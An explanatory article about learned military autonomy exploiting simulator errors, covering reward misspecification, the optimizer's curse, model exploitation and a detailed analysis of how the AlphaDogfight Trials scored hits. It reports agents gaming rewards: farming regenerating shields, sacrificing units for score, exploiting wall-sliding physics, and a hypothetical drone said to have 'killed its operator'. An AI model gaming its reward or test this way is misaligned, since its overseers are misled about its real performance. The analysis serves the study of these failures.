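# How learned military autonomy exploits unrealistic simulators

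## What does it mean for a military AI to exploit its simulator?

Military autonomy is software that flies, drives, aims or plans for armed forces with little or no moment-to-moment human control. Engineers often build it by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error, and they run most of the trials in a simulator, where a crash does no real damage. No simulator matches the world exactly, so a program that practises in one millions of times can learn to win in ways that work only there. Researchers say such a program exploits its simulator. It performs very well in simulation but may fail on a real aircraft or vehicle.

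### How reinforcement learning works

A hypothetical small drone patrols a stretch of border at night, looking for smugglers on foot. The software that controls it is the *agent*. Several times a second, the agent receives an *observation*, which might consist of the drone's position, battery charge and camera detections, and responds with an *action*, such as a change of heading or height. The *policy* is the function that maps observations to actions, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers. After each action, the simulator returns a *reward*, a number the designers chose to stand for success, perhaps +1 when the drone finds a smuggler and −5 when it crashes. An *episode* is one run, from take-off to landing or crash.

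At the start the policy acts more or less at random. The training program then adjusts the network so that actions which led to high reward become more likely, and repeats this over a very large number of episodes. The quantity it tries to make as large as possible is the expected total reward:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E means the average over many episodes, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The calculation includes nothing else, so a patrol manual, or common sense about what a drone is for, affects training only if someone has written it into the reward or the simulator.

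Real projects choose rewards in much the same way. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes an "artificial commander" trained at the US Army Research Laboratory to lead an attack across a dry riverbed in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent gained 10 points when its force crossed the riverbed and 10 for each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 when its force retreated across it and 10 for each of its own units that the enemy destroyed.

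An agent learning to fight also needs an opponent. A scripted one works at first, but the agent soon learns its patterns. Engineers therefore often use *self-play*, in which the agent fights copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent improves as it does.

### Why militaries train in simulators

*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) defines a simulator as software in which actions have no real consequences. This lets engineers run many copies side by side, reset the world to any moment, and try different actions from exactly the same position. They can't do this with real fighter aircraft, and a policy that starts by acting at random would destroy many of them.

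Speed matters as much as cost and danger. Goecks and colleagues ran the StarCraft version of the Army's battle 12,800 times a day on 35 processors and still found it too slow, because the agent needed more than 40 million steps of practice and got only 8 million a day. They also trained a commander in OpSim, a simulator the military uses for planning, where 39 parallel workers ran 212,000 battles in 44 hours. The simulated mission takes about eight hours in real time, so if every battle had run its full length, a real brigade would have needed more than 190 years of continuous fighting to get the same experience.

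Some of that experience cannot be obtained in peacetime, because armed forces have little or no record of fights against a modern opponent of similar strength and cannot stage one. The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, gave this reason in 2020 when it called the F-35 fighter's simulator "the only venue, other than actual combat against near-peer adversaries", that could adequately evaluate the aircraft. The F-35 has a human pilot and needed only 64 simulated trials. A learned policy needs thousands of fights at the least, so the argument applies to it more strongly. Reliance on simulators is also growing. In January 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, made faster AI-enabled simulation one of its seven flagship AI projects, under the name Ender's Foundry.

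### Artifacts and exploits

A *simulator artifact* is a feature of a simulator that differs from reality because of an error, simplification or omission. Every simulator has them. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a simulator replaces the physical world with mathematical models and approximations, and that its builders must leave things out for it to run at a useful speed.

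An *exploit* is learned behaviour whose advantage depends on a simulator artifact and disappears without it. A policy can therefore train in a badly wrong simulator without exploiting anything, so long as its way of winning doesn't depend on the wrong parts. Aljalbout and colleagues draw a related distinction between how much the simulated and real worlds differ and how differently a particular policy performs in them. The second is the *sim-to-real gap*, roughly the policy's performance J(π) in the simulator minus its J(π) in reality. A robust policy may perform just as well despite a large difference between the worlds, while a single small error can ruin a policy whose whole method depends on it.

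Exploiting a simulator doesn't require cunning. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from AI research, point out that human players respect many unwritten limits because of common sense or physical intuition. A learning agent is bound only by the limits that the programmers built.

Artifacts that matter in military simulators fall into three kinds. One is the *physics shortcut*, an artifact in how the simulator handles motion, terrain, contact or numerical calculation. For example, a simulated helicopter keeps full lift in even the tightest turn, so the policy learns to out-turn every missile. Less dramatic physics shortcuts are common. Aljalbout and colleagues note that most simulators treat motors as if they delivered the commanded force instantly, which real motors never do.

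A *sensor idealization* is a simulator artifact in the agent's observations. Simulated sensors often lack the delays, drift and patchy noise of real ones. For example, a simulated destroyer receives the exact position of every submarine each second, and its policy learns to fire without searching.

An *engagement-rule gap* is an artifact in how the simulator scores hits, losses, safety rules or the end of a fight. If a simulated tank duel stops at the first hit, the policy learns to charge across open ground, because return fire already in the air never lands. Civilian robotics has the same problem. *Physical AI (2026)*, a survey of learning machines, describes a simulator that credits a robot with inserting a part once the part reaches the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture.

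### Four versions of one drone

People often say "exploited the simulator" about any disappointing or surprising result, which hides the cause. The hypothetical versions of the patrol drone below show the different causes. In each, the drone earns a very high reward in the simulator.

In the first version, the programmers forgot to make hills block the camera's view. The policy learns to hover low behind a ridge, where nobody on the far side can shoot at it, and detect smugglers through the rock. On the real border, the camera would show only the hillside. This is an exploit caused by a sensor idealization. Making the simulated hills opaque would confirm the cause, because the advantage would then disappear in the simulator too.

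Now suppose the hills are opaque and the simulator also models fog accurately, but the engineers trained the drone only on clear nights. On the first foggy night it finds almost no one. Its skill was real, since it does as well on clear nights at the border as it did in the simulator. It also fails in the simulator if the engineers switch on the fog. The drone fails because of *unfamiliar conditions*, which its training did not cover. *Physical AI* distinguishes this "distribution gap" from errors in the simulator's motion, sensing or scoring because the remedy is different. The drone needs more varied practice, and a more accurate simulator would not help if the practice in it stayed the same.

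*BVR Sim* (2026), a paper on an open simulator for air combat beyond visual range, reports how a policy trained only on a simulated F-16 performed when it flew four other aircraft without further training. The policy won 45.5% of its one-on-one fights on average when the low-level controller, the software that turns the policy's commands into movements of the aircraft, matched each aircraft. It won 13.2% with the F-16's controller settings. All of these fights took place in simulation, so a mismatch between simulator and reality cannot explain the drop.

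In the third version, the simulator is perfect but the reward is wrong. The designers wanted the drone to find as many smugglers as possible, but their reward counts detections. The drone finds one man, looks away, finds him again, and repeats this until its battery runs low. It would do the same on the real border. This is *reward misspecification*: the reward fails to express what the designer wants, so improving the simulator doesn't help. Dharna and colleagues report almost the same behaviour in a research benchmark based on StarCraft II. Designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back, and the agents learned to let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. In a subtler case, Goecks and colleagues found that the Army's artificial commanders would sacrifice their own units whenever that led to a higher final score,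 and that a penalty for losses was hard to balance against the other goals. The 2023 story of an Air Force drone that "killed its operator", later described as a hypothetical, also involves a bad reward.

Many researchers, including Dharna and colleagues, group exploits and misspecified rewards together as "reward hacking". Dharna and colleagues still separate cases where the reward is at fault from cases where the environment is, but they concede that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task. Engagement-rule gaps are closest to that boundary, and they can be sorted by what the scoring rule gets wrong. If the simulator records a kill where a real shell would have missed, the error is an artifact, but if it records the event correctly and then gives points for something nobody wanted, the reward is misspecified.

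The fourth drone has learned, without instruction, to fly noisily over the northern half of its sector and then wait, high and quiet, over the southern half, where the simulated smugglers have gone to avoid the noise. If real smugglers also turn away from the sound of a drone, the policy has found a new tactic that works on the border too. Such *real discoveries* are a major reason to use reinforcement learning.

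Simulated people are usually simple agents with preset movements and reactions, as Aljalbout and colleagues observe, and a policy can take advantage of wrong assumptions about them. Suppose a patrol's flight path works because smugglers in the simulator run from noise. If they run only because a programmer wrote a line of code telling them to, the flight path is an exploit. A recording of the simulated patrol would look the same whether or not real smugglers would run.

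The most famous machine discovery did not have this difficulty. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game placed a stone where players learn from childhood not to place one. David Silver, a DeepMind researcher, recalled in an interview that Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and strong players have since adopted the idea. Simulated Go has the same rules as real Go, so a move that wins in practice also wins in a match, and the program had no artifact to exploit. Observers who doubted the move could watch the rest of the game. A simulated battle can differ from a real one, so a tactic that wins in simulation may fail in combat.

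### From a win rate to a weapon

A simulated win rate is persuasive evidence for buying or fielding a system because it is easy to understand and compare. The best-known example is the 5–0 score by which a learned policy beat an Air Force pilot in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest in 2020. An exploit raises the win rate. If testers use the simulator in which the policy trained, or another built on the same models, the exploit works as well in testing as it did in training, and the score doesn't reveal it. Goecks and colleagues found that such behaviour often goes unnoticed during training and is discovered only when someone carefully examines what the finished policy does. Without that examination, a weapon's exploit would have to be discovered in the field, where lives depend on the weapon.

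Simulated results already inform very large purchases. The F-35 completed its operational testing in September 2023 with 64 trials in a simulator, against modern threats that the services could not reproduce on their outdoor ranges. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* report for that year, the simulator had 65 known deficiencies when those trials began, some in its model of the F-35 and others in its models of the enemy. The office reviewed the workarounds and judged the testing adequate. DOT&E delivered a classified assessment in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March.

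That may well have been a sound judgement for a piloted aircraft. Its pilots learned to fly in real aircraft, its weapons had gone through live trials, and nobody had searched the simulator over millions of episodes for whatever scored best. A learned policy may have trained only in the simulator. If that simulator had 65 known deficiencies, any of them could explain the policy's success, and the testers would have to rule out each one, along with any they did not know about.

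Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed operational testing, and an assessment based exclusively on computer modelling or simulation does not count. The rule leaves out many small drones because it covers only major programmes, and low-rate production can still mean large numbers. When the F-35 finished its simulated trials, it was still formally in low-rate production, and Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the manufacturer had already built more than 900.

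## Why does training seek out a simulator's errors?

Sixty-four trials in a simulator will probably miss most of its flaws. Millions of training episodes are much more likely to find the flaws that help a policy, because training keeps whatever raises the score, whether or not the advantage is real. Picking the highest of many imperfect scores is enough to favor policies that benefit from the simulator's errors, and the size of this effect can be calculated with simple statistics.

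### The winner's score is partly error

A policy's score in the simulator has two parts:

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

A policy's simulator score, J_sim(π), is the sum of J_real(π), the score it would get in reality, and e(π), the sim-to-real gap, which is negative when the simulator underrates the policy. Training selects for the highest J_sim without measuring the two parts separately, so a policy can score highest because it is good or because the simulator overrates it. Usually both are true.

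Suppose engineers have 1,000 policies for the patrol drone, each worth exactly 50 points on the real border. The simulator is right on average, but it overrates some policies and underrates others. Its errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two thirds of the policies score between 45 and 55. On average, the highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies 3.24 standard deviations above the middle. The top-scoring policy therefore scores about 66 in the simulator, 16 points above its real value, entirely because of simulator error.

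The figure of 3.24 comes from a general formula for the average of the largest of n independent draws, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives:

∫ v · n · F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(v) dv

Here f(v) is the height of the bell curve at v, and F(v) is the probability that a single draw falls below v. The winner's undeserved lead grows slowly with the number of policies, from about 8 points among 10 to 16 among 1,000 and 24 among a million.

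Real candidates also differ in quality. If true quality and simulator error each have a standard deviation of 5 points, the simulated scores have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1. The winner then scores about 23 points above average, but on average only half of that lead is real, because quality and error contribute equally to the spread. In general, the real share is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances.

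| Spread of true quality | Spread of simulator error | Winner's lead in the simulator | Winner's lead in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 0 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 23 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 36 | 7 |

In the last row, the simulator's errors are twice as large as in the row above. The winner scores much higher in simulation but performs worse in reality, so a buyer who compared the two programmes by simulated score would choose the one with the poorer simulator.

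### The optimizer's curse and simulation optimization bias

Decision analysts described this effect before roboticists did. Companies often estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen project will, on average, be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. With three equally valuable projects, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations, and with ten it is 1.54.

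The proof doesn't require bell curves or independent errors. Let A be the project with the highest estimate and B the project that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. Since B's estimate is right on average, A's must be either too high or exactly right on average.

The optimizer's curse is smaller when the estimates share errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of an oil company comparing several ways to develop one field. All the estimates rely on the same guess about how much oil is in the ground, so a mistake in that guess raises or lowers them together without favouring any one plan.

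Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, carried the idea over to robots. Engineers rarely know a machine's exact masses, friction or time delays, so the paper treats these numbers as random and writes them as ξ. The engineers draw n sets of values, which gives n slightly different simulators, and train one policy on all of them. The policy's adjustable numbers are θ, its score in one simulator is J(θ, ξ), and its average score over the n simulators is Ĵₙ(θ). The *simulation optimization bias* is

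b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0

where both maxima run over θ and E averages over ξ. The first term is the score of the best policy for the n sampled simulators, measured in those same simulators. The second is the best score that any single policy could average over every possible simulator. The first can't be smaller, because it allows a different θ for each sample and so rewards fitting the sample's peculiarities. The second requires one θ for everything. The bias shrinks as n grows and is largest for a policy that trains on a single simulator.

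Muratore and colleagues tested this on two real machines: a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre, and a cart that moves to keep a pole upright. Policies trained on a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial, whereas policies trained with domain randomization, which varies the simulator's parameters, mostly succeeded. The failures could have come from exploits or from policies too finely tuned to one set of parameters, and the experiment doesn't show which.

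The formula also assumes that reality is one of the possible simulators. This assumption holds when the simulator has the wrong friction value, but not when the programmers left something out. If every version of the simulator lacks wind, the policy can exploit still air in all of them, and b will be small.

### A policy can steer towards the errors

The bell-curve example treats each policy's error as an independent random draw. A real simulator's errors come from how it is built. For example, it may use an equation that is inaccurate at steep angles or leave out a sensor's delay, and the same mistake is then present in every episode. Averaging a policy's scores over 10,000 runs reduces random variation, but it doesn't change e(π).

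Simulator errors also cluster in conditions that nobody has checked. Engineers can check a simulator only where they have real measurements, and those come mostly from the conditions in which people normally fly or drive. Training does not by itself keep a learned policy within those conditions.

Training can find the simulator's errors because e(π) depends on the policy's own behaviour. A mistake in the simulator affects a policy's score only if the policy's choices lead to a situation where the mistake matters, and the effect grows the longer the policy stays there. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same dependence: training uses the simulator in the situations the current policy brings about, and these change as the policy changes.

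Suppose simulated hills block a drone's camera everywhere except in one valley, where some terrain data is missing. A policy that acts at random occasionally drifts into the valley and detects a few more smugglers there than elsewhere. Training makes the actions that led there slightly more likely. The next version of the policy spends more time in the valley and collects more reward, which makes those actions more likely still, until the drone flies to the valley straight after take-off. Training can produce such a policy even if none of 1,000 random policies would stay in the valley, so the 16 points in the worked example may be far too low for a real training run.

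Researchers have measured this most clearly in *model-based reinforcement learning*, where a program first learns a simulator from recorded experience and then trains a policy inside it. They call the policy's use of the simulator's mistakes *model exploitation*. *World Models* (2018) describes an experiment in which an agent had to dodge fireballs that monsters shot from across a room in the video game Doom. The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, trained a neural network to predict what would happen next, and trained the agent entirely inside those predictions. The agent scored one point for each time step it survived, up to 2,100.

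With the learned simulator at its most predictable setting, the agent averaged 2,086 points in the simulator and 193 in the actual game, where an agent that pressed buttons at random averaged 210. The simulated monsters never fired at that setting, so the agent could not learn to dodge. In other runs the monsters did fire, and the agent found ways of moving that made fireballs vanish as they formed. According to the paper, such a policy usually ends up in states far from the recorded play, where the network's predictions are wrong.

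Hand-written simulators have the same problem. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) ran nine navigation policies on a wheeled robot in a laboratory and in a 3D-scanned copy of the same room. In the simulator, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, a common feature of game engines because it makes movement smooth for human players. Some policies had learned to use this to cut corners, apparently travelling through the walls. The real robot stopped when it touched anything. Nearly all nine policies succeeded almost every time in the simulated room, but the correlation between their simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. When the researchers tested the same policies in the simulator with sliding switched off, the correlation rose to 0.844, so this one physics shortcut had caused most of the mismatch.

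Recent work shows that a learned simulator's errors shift as the policy changes. In *WoVR* (2026), Jiang, Zhou and colleagues trained robot-arm policies inside a learned video simulator. Success in the learned simulator kept rising, while success lagged in LIBERO, the standard simulated robotics benchmark it imitated. When the learned simulator was built from 1,500 recordings of the original policy, policies trained in it succeeded 75.8% of the time. Adding 1,000 more recordings of the original policy raised this to 77.5%. Adding 1,000 recordings of the newly trained policy instead raised it to 82.5%, because they covered the situations that policy actually reached. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes the same problem in another system, where a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

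*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulated mazes. Its learned simulators predicted 87.6% of moves correctly in ten-by-ten mazes, and such mistakes can let an agent pass through walls. The researchers corrected the simulators with 1,600 judgements, made by a program instead of people, about which of two imagined routes was more realistic. Spreading the judgements evenly raised accuracy to 93.2%. Concentrating them where the simulator was least certain, usually because it had little training data, raised it to 97.2%.

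### How large can the reversal be?

A simulator misleads engineers when it gives the worse policy a higher score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models of the world as exploitable if some policy π scores higher than another policy π′ under one model and lower under the other. Its main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains at least one policy along with every small adjustment to it. On such a set, two models are always exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

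The reasoning is geometric and starts from all the small changes that training could make to a policy. If one of these changes raises the policy's score in the simulator but lowers it in reality, the old and new policies form a reversed pair. If no policy has such a change, the simulator and reality must agree on every comparison between policies. Keeping only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because the theorem applies to those too.

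This result alone would not worry an engineer much, since the reversed pair might differ by a millionth of a point. The paper therefore also asks when reversals must stay small. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for what happens next, taken over every situation and action. The discount γ makes a policy look ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The simulator and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than ε points each as long as

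1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With γ = 0.99, a policy looks about 100 steps ahead, and the highest possible total is 100 points. If δ is 1 in 10,000, the formula limits reversals to about 1 point. The limit rises to about 9 points if δ is 1 in 1,000, and to about 50 if δ is 1 in 100, which is a very weak limit. A drone that acts ten times a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds, so even a short fight has a long horizon.

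These figures describe the worst case. δ is set by the simulator's worst mistake, so one badly modeled situation can make it large even if the rest is perfect. Many physics simulators compute a single next position, and if that position is even slightly off, δ is 1. The theorems then guarantee nothing, although the simulator may still be usable. They also assume a finite number of situations, an agent that observes everything and a fixed reward, so they fit physics shortcuts better than sensor idealizations or engagement-rule gaps.

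### Why self-play doesn't correct the errors

In a simulated battle, self-play can't expose a tactic's weakness if the simulator doesn't represent it, because the opponent trains in the same simulator. Self-play is a better safeguard in Go, where the simulated game is the real game and an opponent that keeps improving can find and punish unsound tactics.

If a simulator lets a helicopter keep full lift in even the tightest turn, its opponent can't use a tactic that would work in a real fight, which is to wait for the helicopter to lose height and then attack. The most the opponent can do is learn the same turns. After a million fights, both sides fly turns that no real helicopter could, and each wins about half the time, so the error doesn't show up in the win rate.

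Self-play removes exploits that have a counter inside the simulator, but it doesn't make the simulator more accurate. Kadian and colleagues mention a game of hide-and-seek built by the AI company OpenAI, in which the agents learned to abuse the physics engine and "surf" on top of obstacles. An opponent could learn to fix the obstacles in place first, and surfing would stop working, but the opponent would have trained against an attack that is impossible in reality. Worse, two policies that are both searching for an advantage can push a fight into strange situations that neither would reach against an ordinary opponent, where nobody has checked the simulator's accuracy.

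Human players or opponents trained differently help only if the simulator can represent what they contribute. For example, a human pilot may know that a real helicopter couldn't make a particular turn, but can't make the simulated helicopter fall.

### When simulator errors are harmless

Many policies work well despite errors in their simulators. An error doesn't affect the choice of policy if it changes every score by the same amount. For example, a bug that adds 5 points to each patrol, whatever the drone does, makes the scores wrong but doesn't change how the policies rank. An error also does no harm if it affects only situations the policy can't reach or gains nothing by reaching, such as a poor model of icing in a simulator for desert patrols.

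*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) favours measures of whether a simulator ranks policies correctly, because the ranking matters more than the scores. One of these measures penalizes a wrong ranking more heavily when the policies differ more in real-world performance.

Some errors make the simulated task harder than the real one. Training does not seek these out, because they lower the score. In the Doom experiment, at one level of randomness added to the learned simulator, the agent averaged 918 points in the simulator and 1,092 in the actual game. Such errors may still cause training to reject a tactic that would have worked.

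Simulator errors also affect the choice less when policies differ greatly in real performance. Smith and Winkler considered three projects whose true values were a fixed distance apart. When the gap between adjacent projects equals one standard deviation of the estimation error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. At a gap of three standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07, and the company picks the best project 98% of the time. By the same logic, a simulator can be accurate enough to tell a competent policy from a hopeless one but too inaccurate to choose between two strong ones.

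Planning only a few steps ahead also helps, because small errors have less time to build up. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested a method that plans a short way ahead in a learned simulator, acts, and then replans from the new situation. When the task was to swing a jointed pendulum upright, the predicted and actual scores differed little. The paper suggests that the short horizon and constant replanning were probably responsible, and notes that its simulators for other tasks may be less accurate.

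The wheeled robot's simulator could be quite inaccurate without harm. Kadian and colleagues added random variation to the simulated robot's movements to imitate a real robot's imprecision, but the simulator predicted real performance best without it, perhaps because their model of the variation was wrong. With sliding turned off, the best simulator still moved the robot exactly 25 centimetres on every forward command.

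## What did the AlphaDogfight winner gain from its simulator?

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air combat contest, from September 2019 to August 2020. A learned policy won and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The contest is a good place to look for exploits because the simulator's scoring rules are public and engineers from both finalists have explained how their policies learned to fight.

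### The contest

DARPA wanted to know whether software could learn to dogfight, or fight close enough for pilots to see each other. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the goal was "to earn the respect of a fighter pilot". The contest also prepared for Air Combat Evolution, a larger programme that later flew learned policies on the X-62A, a modified F-16.

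Eight teams entered, ranging from Lockheed Martin to a four-person firm. Heron Systems, a Maryland company with about 30 employees, won. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator around JSBSim, an open-source flight dynamics model. JSBSim took each policy's commands for the control surfaces and throttle 50 times per simulated second and calculated how an F-16 would move in response.

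*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how APL ran the contest. In the first two trials, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams fought only opponents that APL supplied. The simplest, nicknamed Zombie, flew straight and level like a cruise missile. The most advanced had learned by self-play. The final trial took place online over three days in August 2020. The teams fought APL's opponents on the first day and each other in a round robin on the second. The best four then played a knockout, with 20 fights per match from positions that favoured neither side. Heron beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 and Lockheed beat PhysicsAI 13–2 in the semi-finals, and Heron beat Lockheed 16–4 in the final.

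That afternoon Heron's policy, call sign Falco, fought a human pilot, call sign Banger. Banger had graduated from the Air Force Weapons School's F-16 instructor course and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. He lost all five fights without hitting Falco once.

Lockheed's policy also beat a weapons-school graduate 5–0 at the event, though this result got much less attention. Heron's advantage over human pilots therefore can't have come only from its design. The two policies learned by different methods, but they used the same flight model and gun, and both had exact information about the enemy.

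### How the simulator scored a hit

The simulated F-16s fired no bullets. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, the Lockheed team's account, explain that the simulator used a *weapon engagement zone* (WEZ), a region in front of the aircraft in which it counted the weapon as hitting. The zone was a cone 2 degrees wide that extended from the nose and covered distances from 500 to 3,000 ft. An opponent inside the cone lost health at a rate per second of

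D(d) = (3000 − d) / 2500

where d is the distance between the two aircraft in feet. The rate is 0 at 3,000 ft, 0.4 at 2,000 ft and 1 at 500 ft. Closer than 500 ft, it drops to 0. An aircraft lost when it ran out of health or went below 1,000 ft, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won*, called the simulated weapon "essentially a laser beam", which is about right. The table compares it with the F-16's real cannon, using approximate figures for the cannon.

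| | AlphaDogfight simulator | Real F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a shot to arrive | None | 0.6 seconds against an oncoming aircraft 3,000 ft away |
| Ammunition | Unlimited | 500 rounds, or 5 seconds of firing |
| Accuracy needed | Any aim within 1 degree of the target counts in full | Most rounds stay within a quarter of a degree of the line of aim |
| Knowledge of the enemy | Exact, 50 times a second | Limited by eyesight and sensors |
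| Head-on collision | No penalty in the published rules | Likely to destroy both aircraft |

Exact knowledge of the enemy is a sensor idealization, because each policy could read its opponent's position, speed, attitude, rotation rate and remaining health without simulated sensor noise, and never had to search for the opponent. The other rows are engagement-rule gaps.

Pope and colleagues don't include collisions in their list of ways a fight could end, and DeMay and colleagues don't mention collisions at all. A policy that flew straight through its opponent would apparently have faced no penalty, though neither team states this outright. Neither team describes any effect of damage on flying either, so an aircraft with 5% of its health left seems to have turned and shot as well as an undamaged one.

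Justin Mock, a commentator at the event, praised Heron's "superhuman aiming ability" in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020), but the score didn't require the fine aim that a real cannon needs. At 1,000 ft the cone is 35 ft across, slightly more than an F-16's wingspan, whereas most of a real burst would pass through a circle about 8 ft across. A policy could point 15 ft to one side of the enemy's centre and still do full damage. Heron's policy held its nose within 1 degree of the target better than any rival, but DeMay and colleagues don't report how finely it aimed within that margin.

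Researchers still use guns of this kind. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models cannon fire as a zone 8 degrees wide and 3.5 km long, nearly four times the AlphaDogfight range. A target inside the zone has an 80% chance of being destroyed at every step. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) gives each aircraft only five missiles but unlimited gun ammunition, though the gun works only under strict firing conditions.

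### One head-on pass

Heron most often attacked by flying straight at its opponent and shooting as the two aircraft closed. This worked so well because of the damage formula.

Suppose two aircraft approach each other at a combined speed of v feet per second. The distance between them falls from 3,000 to 500 ft in 2500/v seconds. Over that stretch the damage rate climbs steadily from 0 to 1, so it averages 0.5. An aircraft that keeps its nose on the target throughout therefore does

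0.5 × 2500/v = 1250/v

of damage. If each aircraft flies at 400 knots, they close at 800 knots, or about 1,350 ft per second. The pass lasts 1.85 seconds and does 0.93 of damage. If an aircraft starts with a health of 1, that is 93% of a kill, and at any closing speed below about 740 knots a single perfect pass is fatal.

Pope and colleagues don't give the starting health, so the 93% depends on the assumption that it was near 1. Their description of the final supports this. In most fights, Lockheed's aircraft did not survive the first head-on exchange, and Heron's survived with only a little health left. But they also report that training fights sometimes ended a single step after the first shot, even though one step can remove at most 0.02 of health. Either those fights started with lower health or something else ended them, such as a dive below 1,000 ft.

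Most of the damage comes late in the pass. The stretch from 800 to 500 ft takes up 12% of the time and contributes 23% of the damage. According to Pope and colleagues, Lockheed's policy tended to break off its attack at about 800 ft to get into a better position for the next exchange, while Heron's kept closing. At a closing speed of 700 knots, a Lockheed aircraft that stopped shooting at 800 ft would do 0.82 damage, leaving Heron's aircraft with 0.18 of its health. A Heron aircraft that shot until 500 ft would do 1.06, enough to destroy Lockheed's. Lockheed scored 7% more shots than Heron in the final, but from farther away, so each did less damage.

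A real gun's ammunition limit would probably have mattered only a little. A Navy F/A-18 squadron commander, writing for The War Zone, counted 15 valid gun attacks by Heron's policy in the five fights against Banger, or three per fight. If each attack lasted a full pass, a fight would have taken about 5.5 seconds of firing, slightly more than an F-16 has ammunition for.

The bullets' missing flight time also matters less than it might seem, because an oncoming target moves mostly along the line of fire. While a real round crossed 3,000 ft, a target turning at 9 g (nine times the force of gravity), the F-16's limit, would move about 58 ft sideways. Over 1,000 ft it would move only about 6 ft. Since 84% of the damage in a pass comes from inside 2,000 ft, an attacker firing real bullets would mainly lose its long-range shots. The accuracy requirement is a bigger obstacle, because a real gun would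 have to be aimed about four times as precisely.

### How the policies learned to attack head-on

Heron did not instruct its policy to do this. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, said the policy's reward depended mainly on the distance to the target and the *track angle*, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the target. Heron trained many versions of the policy in a league, where they fought each other and the most successful survived. The version Heron entered in AlphaDogfight had the equivalent of 31 years of flying time.

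Darcey offers a plausible guess at how the tactic appeared. As the policies improved, they all learned the conventional manoeuvres for getting behind an opponent, and defended against these so well that many fights ended in draws. Some policies then found that they could shoot on the way in, before the turning started. These won more often, so the league kept them. Every opponent in the league had the same gun and the same exact information, and under the published rules neither side had to fear a collision. A rival could counter the attack only by shooting back more accurately or getting out of the way.

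The origin of the tactic is easier to trace at Lockheed, because Pope and colleagues published the reward formulas. Their system consisted of three policies and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. One of the three earned the most for pointing at the enemy from behind its tail, much as human pilots try to do. The other two, the "shooters", had a different main term:

−(θ/180)^(4/9)

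Here θ is the track angle in degrees. The penalty is 0 when the aircraft points straight at the enemy and 1 when it points directly away. The small exponent makes the last few degrees count most, which gave shooters a strong reason to aim precisely. Closing the angle from 10 degrees to 1 degree reduces the penalty by 0.18, compared with only 0.03 for closing it from 100 to 91 degrees. The penalty does not depend on which way the enemy is facing, so pointing at its nose scored the same as pointing at its tail. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters consequently learned to attack from every side, "including head on".

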